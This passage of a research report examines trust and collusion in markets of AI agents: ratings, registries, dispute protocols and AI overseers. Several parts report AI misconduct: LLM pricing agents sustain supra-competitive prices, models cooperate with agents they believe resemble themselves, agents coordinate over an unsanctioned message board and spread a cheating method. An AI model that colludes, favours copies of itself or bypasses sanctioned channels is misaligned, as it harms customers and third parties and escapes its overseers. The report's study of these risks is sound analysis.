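as long as α(*r* − *c*) > β(1 − *c*). Otherwise, honest sellers earn too little to stay and trade stops.

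The table shows this for a market where *r* is 0.8, *c* is 0.2, 90 per cent of honest sellers get the good label, and indifferent buyers decide by coin toss.

| | 10% of cheats labelled good | 60% of cheats labelled good |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sellers | 92% | 83% |
| Visits that lead to a sale | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| Visits in which a seller cheats the buyer | 4.5% | 13.3% |

The less accurate labels raise the platform's revenue by under 1 per cent and roughly triple the number of cheated buyers. Removing fake reviews would cost this platform money and also slightly reduce its revenue. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin find that it can even be worth spending money to make the labels less accurate.

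The platform can't inflate ratings without limit, because trade in this example would collapse if more than 67.5 per cent of cheats got the good label. With a commission of 0.5, the limit would be 54 per cent, because honest sellers would have thinner margins. A platform that can set its own commission may therefore earn most by charging a high fee and paying for accurate ratings. The model has only one platform and assumes that buyers know how often the labels are wrong. A purchasing agent new to a market probably wouldn't know this, which would make inflation harder to notice.

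### The Legal Context Protocol

The American Arbitration Association, which has resolved commercial disputes for a century, launched the Legal Context Protocol on 24 June 2026 with the technology company Integra Ledger. The protocol is a free standard for recording the terms of a deal between agents. Its founding contributors include Google, IBM and the payments company Circle.

Under a pre-launch draft of the Legal Context Protocol, the importer's purchasing agent would fetch a small file from a fixed address on the payment firm's website. The file links to the terms and gives their digital fingerprint. The terms can specify which country's law applies and who would hear a dispute. If the agent accepts the terms, it pays, the fingerprint goes into the payment record, and both sides keep a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can recalculate the fingerprint from its copy to prove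 which terms applied.

The protocol does not decide who is right, and the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* states that it "does not make an agreement enforceable". The protocol could prove that the payment agent promised to check the supplier's account, but not that it did so. *ADRP* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, separates disputes over whether an agent took a specified action, which code can settle, from disputes over whether the action met the customer's instructions. The second kind is settled by criteria that the parties agreed beforehand and, if those are not enough, by an arbitrator.

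*Level 4* of the draft Legal Context Protocol, which covers dispute resolution, is only advisory and leaves the choice of enforcement to the parties. It says that resolving disputes afterwards costs too much when there are many small payments, and suggests that a trusted intermediary could compare what the seller promised with what it delivered.

The Association also sells arbitration, so it has an interest in how agents find and choose a forum. The parties can choose another forum. The founders designed the protocol's governance to move to a neutral foundation, but the Association and Integra Ledger were in charge at launch.

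### Standards groups and governments

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, hosts a community group that plans to design a trust score for agents. According to W3C's *Agent Trust Protocol (ATP) Community Group*, Larry Lewis proposed the group on 4 June 2026, and it launched with five supporters and no chair. A community group needs only five supporters to launch, and W3C does not endorse the groups it hosts, so the plan is far from being a W3C standard.

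Other groups are doing some of the same work. In April, W3C's *Call for Participation in Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group* (2026) announced work on credentials that tie agents to the organisations controlling them, and on definitions of trust levels. W3C's *Agent Declaration and Assurance Community Group* introduces a third group, which is working on how platforms could check what an agent declares about itself. If the groups adopt different trust scales, the payment agent could be trusted on one and not on another.

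Estonia has gone furthest towards an official register, though its plan has shrunk considerably. In June 2026, the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) announced "AI ID codes" for agents acting on behalf of people, companies or organisations. An owner could let an agent view data but not change it, or limit how much it spends.

By the autumn, the bill covered only private individuals, with one agent each. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* quotes economy minister Liina Vahtras as saying agents would have no identities of their own. People would register an extra code for themselves, and a central database would show which agent acts for whom. ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* adds that the person would remain responsible for what the agent does.

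Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, called the bill dangerous in its current form. One of its managers argued that registration achieves nothing unless agents can also prove their identity as securely as people can with an Estonian ID card. No ministry had approved the bill by the deadline. Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia's Code for AI* that the cabinet still approved it on 12 November, which left the decision to parliament. Even if the bill passes, the importer could not register its purchasing agent under the initial rules, because the importer is a company.

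China has announced its first national standard for connecting AI agents. It includes seven sub-standards and a single framework for managing the identities of all agents, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, which cites the South China Morning Post. That would make it much broader than Estonia's plan.

Britain's ARIA is funding research instead of writing rules. In the thesis for its Scaling Trust programme, Obadia (2026) argues that AI is sharply lowering the costs of finding a partner, negotiating terms and enforcing an agreement. The thesis proposes a direction for research and does not provide a system that agents can join.

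None of these projects yet gives the importer a history of the payment agent's conduct. Estonia's register would identify an agent's owner, and the Legal Context Protocol would prove the terms of a deal. The importer would still have to rely on a private platform or a blockchain ledger for ratings.

### Guarding the guardians

The ledger's operator could take bribes, favour friends or neglect the work. An inspector could watch the operator, but then somebody would have to watch the inspector, and so on. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The social leverage effect* that this regress can end because some duties are much easier to watch than others.

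Some Japanese villages, for example, hired "detectives" to protect communal forests from overuse. Villagers could not see what every household did in the forest, but they could much more easily tell whether a few detectives were taking bribes. A corrupt detective would lose his good reputation.

In one mathematical model, customers decide whether to trust an actor, who can then deliver honestly at a cost or cheat. At other times, the actor can pay an institution that monitors deliveries and fines cheats. This payment is less than honest delivery costs, and the actor gains nothing from it except a better reputation.

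In a numerical example of the simplest case, customers refuse anyone without a known record. Honest delivery costs an actor 0.5, and being trusted is worth 2. The actor has an even chance of playing the trust game in the next round, and customers have a one-in-four chance of learning what it did. Honest delivery therefore brings 0.25 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.25 in future business, which is half its cost, so the actor does better by cheating, however patient it is.

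An actor's contribution to the institution is only 0.17, and customers learn of it three times in four. An actor will contribute if it values the next round at least a quarter as much as the current one. Suppose 80 per cent of actors contribute, and the institution turns each unit it collects into three units of incentives, split equally between fines and monitoring.

The fine for cheating is then 0.2, so honesty costs only 0.3 more than cheating, and customers learn about 65 per cent of deliveries. Being trusted is worth 1.8 to a cheat after the fine, so honest delivery now brings 0.65 × 0.5 × 1.8, or about 0.59, in future business. An actor will deliver honestly if it values the next round at least 51 per cent as much as this one. If the institution had produced only a third of a unit of incentives from each unit it collected, no actor would have delivered honestly, however patient it was.

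Customers trust contributors because people patient enough to contribute are often patient enough to deliver honestly. But some will contribute and then cheat, as an actor in this example does if it values the next round at 40 per cent of this one. If too many contributors are like this, customers can no longer rely on a record of contributing.

The model fits evidence that Lie-Panis and colleagues cite from 23 societies, where people were more honest without enforcement if their society had better institutions. This is a correlation, and good institutions may also make people more honest. The model leaves out differences in power and people who use the institution for their own gain. Those omissions matter for a large platform, which could do much more harm than a member who fails to contribute.

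### When the watchers are agents

Unlike forest detectives, AI overseers can log every decision, so people can check a sample. If an overseer gets 1 per cent of its decisions wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. That chance is the same whether the overseer makes ten thousand decisions a day or ten million, so the number people need to check stays small as the market grows. A random sample would probably miss a single bribe involving the importer's $40,000, so people should check large payments more often.

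However, performing a visible duty is weaker evidence of an agent's character. In the model, the temptation to cheat is the same in every round, so a patient actor is safe to deal with. Temptation varies in a real market, where a record of paying every contribution on time is no better than a record of small transfers for predicting what an agent will do with $40,000.

Adding more overseers may not help much. If two independent overseers each miss 10 per cent of frauds, only 1 per cent will get past both. If they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, they will still miss 10 per cent. Markets would need overseers from different developers, and ideally some checks that do not use a language model.

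An overseer also needs something to lose. The company that supplies it can lose contracts, so the overseer's errors should count against that company's reputation. *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians* describes a similar chain in aviation. Supervisors check mechanics, airline safety departments check supervisors, national authorities audit the airlines, and elected officials answer for the authorities. Each higher level has fewer people to watch, and their actions are more visible. A market for agents could work the same way, with AI overseers watching the agents, the overseers' suppliers answering for them, and a few named people auditing the suppliers in public. Lie-Panis and colleagues' argument probably carries over if the chain ends with such people, but it is much weaker if every level is another agent.

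### Who should have a say?

Even honest operators can write rules that the people living under them reject. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) argues that algorithms are already institutions, because they structure how people interact and affect who gets what. AI agents both apply the rules of these institutions and act under them. Agents work too fast for periodic human checks, so the usual proposal is to control them with more software, such as systems for identity, registration and licensing. Almeida and colleagues object that each added layer of software leaves people less room to decide.

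They want people to set and record each agent's objectives, lead the audits, and help design the rules. They favour many local experiments over one central authority, and point to the controlled environments where Australian public servants try out AI tools.

If a platform raised the bond to $42,000 for every payment agent, small payment firms might have to leave. Their employees could lose their jobs, and customers could face higher prices. Under the sample constitution given earlier, only agents' principals could vote on the bond, so the employees would have no say, and neither would customers without an agent in the market.

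Deciding who counts as affected is hard, though, and consulting on every fee would take months. Almeida and colleagues do not explain how human-led audits could keep up with agents. Auditing a sample would help with routine decisions but would not settle who should write the rules.

The alternative is to let platforms compete. A platform could change a bad rule in a day, and two platforms could try different bonds and compare the results. Members who disliked the rules could leave, without anyone having to define who was affected. The argument for competition is strong when members can leave easily and when any harm from the rules falls on them rather than on outsiders.

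A payment agent with 98 good ratings on one platform becomes a newcomer on the next if its ratings stay behind, so it may put up with bad rules rather than leave. LF Decentralized Trust's *ToIP and DIF Announce Three New Working Groups* describes a design with no central database, in which all parties hold their own portable records of trusted relationships. That would make leaving easier, but agents could hide their failures, as they could with the credentials in the first section. A fairer arrangement would let an agent take its whole record with it, including outstanding penalties.

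### Would agents choose the laxest ledger?

*Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, a theoretical study, modelled people who could either judge others for themselves or adopt an institution's reputation scores. Use of the institution could spread from person to person, depending on its size and how much antisocial behaviour it tolerated. The study modelled only one institution, so it does not show whether a lax ledger would drive out a strict one if they competed for members.

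That probably depends on whether buyers can tell a strict ledger from a lax one. In a market with 80 honest payment agents and 20 thieves, a strict ledger might approve 76 of the honest agents and 2 of the thieves, while a lax one might approve all 80 honest agents and 16 thieves. The expected loss on a $40,000 transfer would be about $1,000 with a randomly chosen approved agent from the strict ledger and about $6,700 with one from the lax ledger.

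If buyers know which ledger is stricter, they will pay more for an agent from it. Honest agents then have a reason to join it, and the lax ledger is left mainly with thieves. But if buyers see only that an agent is "approved", every agent will prefer the ledger that rejects fewer applicants. Publishing each ledger's error rates would therefore help competition a lot, provided someone independent measured them.

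Better information does not help when the harm falls on outsiders. If a ledger ignores pollution or price-fixing, the buyer and the seller may both prefer that ledger. Chaffer and colleagues warn that activity could shift to places where liability rules favour operators, and that firms may invest less in safety when victims cannot trace the harm.

Common minimum rules would limit this, and platforms could still compete by offering more. Estonia's Platform Work Act brings such rules from an EU directive into national law, so platforms cannot escape the basic protections by moving to another member state. But ERR News reports that Estonia adopted only the minimum the directive required, after lobbying from platforms such as Bolt and Wolt, though unions wanted more. For agents, a useful minimum would include human review of exclusions, independently measured error rates and human-led audits,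 because platforms may have little reason to offer these on their own.

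## When would cooperation among agents harm others?

Economists call cooperation collusion when it benefits the members at the expense of others. The members of a cartel, for example, keep their promises to each other and punish anyone who breaks them, and their customers pay higher prices as a result. A ledger or a contract can support collusion as well as it supports honest trade.

### How a public record can keep prices high

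Suppose two payment agents handle all of a market's foreign transfers, 100 a day. Each transfer costs an agent $10 to make, and fees are in whole dollars. Importers choose the cheaper agent, or split evenly if the fees are the same.

| Fees | First agent's daily profit | Second agent's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $12 | $100 | $100 |
| Both charge $20 | $500 | $500 |
| First charges $19, second charges $20 | $900 | $0 |

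Competition should bring the fee down to $12. It would stop there, because an agent that cut its fee to $11 would double its customers but halve its profit on each. Both agents would prefer $20, but at $20 each is tempted to undercut the other. They face a social dilemma, but this time the importers are better off if the agents don't cooperate.

Suppose both agents charge $20, and any undercutting that is noticed sets off a price war in which both charge $12 for three days, costing each agent $1,200. If fees are private, an agent can offer $19 to ten of its rival's customers and make an extra $90. If the rival usually mistakes the lost business for a slow day and recognises the discount only one time in twenty, the expected loss is $60, so the discount is worth offering. The rival can do the same, so the $20 fee will not last.

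If the ledger publishes every fee, the rival always finds out, and the agent loses $1,200 to gain $90. Even taking all of the rival's customers for a day would gain it only $400. The condition for deterrence is the same as for a bond, with the price war as the penalty, so any chance of detection above 7.5 per cent deters a secret discount that gains $90.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for two sellers who care about future profits. The better a seller can detect its rival's price cuts, the less patient the rival has to be for high prices to last.

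The agents could replace the price war with a contract in which each agrees to pay the other $500 for any day it charges less than $20. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, which has always weakened human cartels, but a smart contract could take the fees from the ledger without a court.

The agents' ratings would not show any of this, because their transfers arrive on time and an importer that has never seen a $12 fee has no reason to complain about paying $20.

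### Danish concrete

In the 1990s, Danish producers of ready-mixed concrete published list prices but gave customers large confidential discounts. The national competition authority thought buyers would shop around more if they knew what others really paid. In October 1993 it decided to collect invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants in three regions and publish them plant by plant.

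*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that average prices of the two grades rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year of the first publication, while inflation was 1 to 2 per cent. The clearest change was around Aarhus, Denmark, where prices at four plants jumped by 20 to 25 per cent between April and July 1994. Those plants' prices had at first varied by up to 30 per cent around the average, but by late 1995 they varied by only 2 to 4 per cent, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

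Albaek and colleagues explain this with the economist George Stigler's 1964 argument that firms can keep prices high together only if they quickly notice when one of them cuts its price. Secret discounts prevent them from noticing, but the published invoices made the discounts visible.

They also considered other explanations. Construction was recovering, and concrete production rose by almost 20 per cent in 1994, but it was still lower than in 1991. The plants had plenty of spare capacity, since they had used only about 41 per cent of their capacity in 1987, when they produced over 50 per cent more than in 1994. Wages and energy prices hardly changed, and cement became cheaper.

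The evidence is strong but not conclusive. Albaek and colleagues had no prices from regions where the authority published nothing, and the authority refused to give them its earlier data. Prices rose much less in the other two regions, perhaps because the authority sampled only half the plants around Copenhagen and because plants in Northern Jutland already had few close competitors. The authority stopped publishing in December 1996.

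The producers' trade association had not already collected these prices. One reason, according to Albaek and colleagues, is that a firm that offers secret discounts also has a reason to lie about them. The authority solved this problem by using invoices. A ledger with proof of payment, exact dates and permanent entries would solve it for agents, so the features that protect honest customers from false ratings would also keep cartel members from lying to each other about discounts.

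More information does not always hurt buyers. In *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (2007), two of the same economists, Overgaard and Møllgaard, later described the literature as divided, because shared information can also help firms plan better, which can benefit buyers.

### Pricing agents in the laboratory

Keppo and colleagues tested whether language models would keep prices high without an agreement. Each seller ran on a version of the DeepSeek-R1 model, which was told to maximise the seller's profit and given a record of up to 100 past rounds. The sellers could not message each other. The table shows averages over ten runs.

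| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two that value future profits | 22% |
| Two, one of which cares only about the current round | 10% |
| Two, one of which cannot see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Three that value future profits | 36% |
| Four that value future profits | 11% |
| Five that value future profits | 3% |

Visible prices therefore mattered here, as they seem to have in Denmark. Adding sellers eventually helped customers too, although prices were higher with three sellers than with two. The models were small by current standards, but Keppo and colleagues report that their main findings also held with GPT-5-mini. In the Cournot market described earlier, too, firms run by language models divided the products between them without exchanging messages.

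### Agents that recognise themselves in each other

Some agents may cooperate without a record or a contract if they believe that they think alike. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, suppose an agent believes that its partner will make the same choice it does with probability *b*, and will otherwise cooperate. If the agent defects, its expected payoff is *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3, or 3 − 2*b*. If it cooperates, it gets 2. Cooperating is therefore better when *b* is more than one half.

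This reasoning is controversial because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether language models follow it anyway. They told each of nine models how similar it was to its partner, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and asked it for ten decisions at each level of similarity.

Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, with most of the change coming before the score reached 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 but never at 100. GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

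Some models cooperated even when the score was meaningless. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models which test the score supposedly came from, and some of these tests compared only random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored the random scores, but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent.

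Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against users or third parties. These games had no customers or other outsiders, so the study does not show that similar agents would fix prices. If two payment agents know that they run on the same model, each might choose not to undercut the other because it expects the other to make the same choice. In Perrault and Wilder's experiment, some models favoured instances like themselves, which makes this more plausible. An agent could also win a partner's trust by inventing a high score.

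A mix of different systems may offer some protection. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices were only 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level when a language model competed with a simpler learning algorithm. They were 21 per cent above it when two versions of the same model competed, one much larger than the other.

A market's operator cannot assume that agents will use only the channels it provides. In the Hugging Face intrusion described earlier, OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

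### Newcomers and dissenters

The two payment agents could not keep their fee at $20 if a third entered at $15. But the newcomer has no record, and the market may also require a bond it cannot afford. Both requirements protect customers, but they also protect the cartel. The established agents would gain from making them stricter, and their principals could vote to do so under a constitution like the sample one. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an economy of agents could increase inequality, and entry rules that favour money and a long history are one way this could happen.

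A ledger can also shut out agents that have done nothing wrong in their dealings. Suppose a group campaigns lawfully against a new airport that most local firms want. The group's agent buys printing, hires halls and always pays on time. If firms rate the agent badly because of the campaign, other agents will treat it as a cheat.

The norm for judging refusals can make this worse. Under Stern Judging, which penalises helping an agent in bad standing, a printer with no objection to the campaign would have to refuse the work to protect its reputation. A few firms' choice to refuse would then become a boycott by the whole market.

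Similarity scores could have the same effect. Kundu and colleagues based some of theirs on moral dilemmas and personality tests. An agent that represents someone with unusual values would probably give unusual answers and get a lower score. Most models also defected when they had no score, so a low score would not make them treat the agent worse than they would without one. But the agent would miss out on the cooperation that the others offered each other.

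A constitution could limit ratings to conduct in a transaction, such as whether the agent paid and delivered. Members could still refuse to work for the campaign, but they could not record its aims as misconduct. The agents would lose some useful information, because a principal's aims occasionally predict its conduct. For example, a group that urges its supporters not to pay their debts may not pay the printer.

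### What the safeguards would cost

One proposed safeguard is to count the effects on outsiders when judging a mechanism. In the example, raising the fee from $12 to $20 increases the agents' combined profit from $200 to $1,000 a day. A test that measured only the agents' payoffs would score this as a large improvement. The high score for contracts in *CoopEval* likewise covers only the players.

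An evaluator has to ask who gains and who loses, as Tewolde recommends, because adding everyone's gains and losses together would also miss the harm to the importers. They lose exactly the $800 that the agents gain, so the total stays the same.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) did this for simulated markets in which the total was also fixed. Customers kept 15 per cent of the gains from trade when agents saw their rivals' full price history and set a new price every round, and 95 per cent when agents saw only summaries of their own results and changed their prices less often.

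Reviewing agreements for harm to others leaves agents unsure which agreements will stand. Two payment agents might agree to share warnings about stolen accounts and to add $1 to their fees to fund this. Importers would pay more but get a safer service. Until someone decides whether that is a good bargain for importers, neither agent can rely on the contract. Approving standard types of contract in advance would cause less doubt than reviewing each one.

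Limiting what competitors can see would counter the cartel more directly. Keppo and colleagues cite the US Justice Department's RealPage case, which targeted information sharing between competitors. Leaving fees out of the ledger would do little harm to trust among the agents, because a fee is weak evidence of whether an agent is reliable, but buyers would lose an easy way to compare prices. Showing fees only to buyers would not work for long, since a payment agent's owner could register a purchasing agent to see them. Buyers could learn the going rate from a published average that names no one, but in a market with two sellers, each could use it to work out the other's fee.

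Hiding prices does not always restore competition. Bichler and colleagues found that hiding prices roughly halved the price rise in one kind of market. In another, they paired an agent that saw everything with one that could not see its rival's price. The second agent learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. Prices were lower than when both agents could see each other's prices, but still about twice the top of the competitive range. They ran each version of this second experiment only once.

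Restricting access to records beyond fees would reduce trust much more. Payment agents hire each other as subcontractors, and without access to each other's records they could not tell a justified refusal from misconduct and would be less able to expose wrongdoing. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on mathematical problems. Some agents spread a way of cheating through the open channels, where others reported it. The researchers recommend monitored channels over closed ones.

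Giving affected people the right to complain would help with harm that nobody predicted. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) asks whether people harmed by the combined effect of many agents' deals can reach someone with the authority to put it right. Under the sample constitution they could not, because only members can report a breach. Even an importer that was a member might not bother to complain about $8 a transfer, so a trade association or consumer group should be able to complain on behalf of many affected parties.

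Such a complaint may not identify a culprit. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* points out that liability rules assume an actor, an action and a harm, but the harm's causes may be spread over thousands of interactions. If each payment agent kept its fee at $20 only because the other did, there may be no agreement to punish. The market could still change the rule that made the high fee possible, for example by no longer publishing fees.

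This would give members less certainty. They would face complaints from people who have no bond or record at stake, and a rival could use one of those people as a front. If a successful complaint could also undo past deals, no payment would be quite final. Limiting the remedy to future rules would preserve most of the members' trust, but the importers would not get a refund.

Tewolde proposes a "mechanism card", modelled on the cards that AI companies publish about their models. It would describe the conditions a mechanism needs to work, its theoretical guarantees, which version the designers tested, how well that version performed, and which safety failures they saw. The card for a payments ledger could include how far fees rose in a test with two sellers and public prices.

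Of these safeguards, the card probably reduces trust the least, and it might even increase trust by telling agents what they can rely on before they join. But a list of failures would also show would-be colluders which settings keep prices high. And a card describes only the agents that took part in the test. Bichler and colleagues found that the same model could price competitively or far above cost, depending on what information its operator gave it and how often it set prices. A market would therefore have to repeat the tests when its members changed their models or how they used them.
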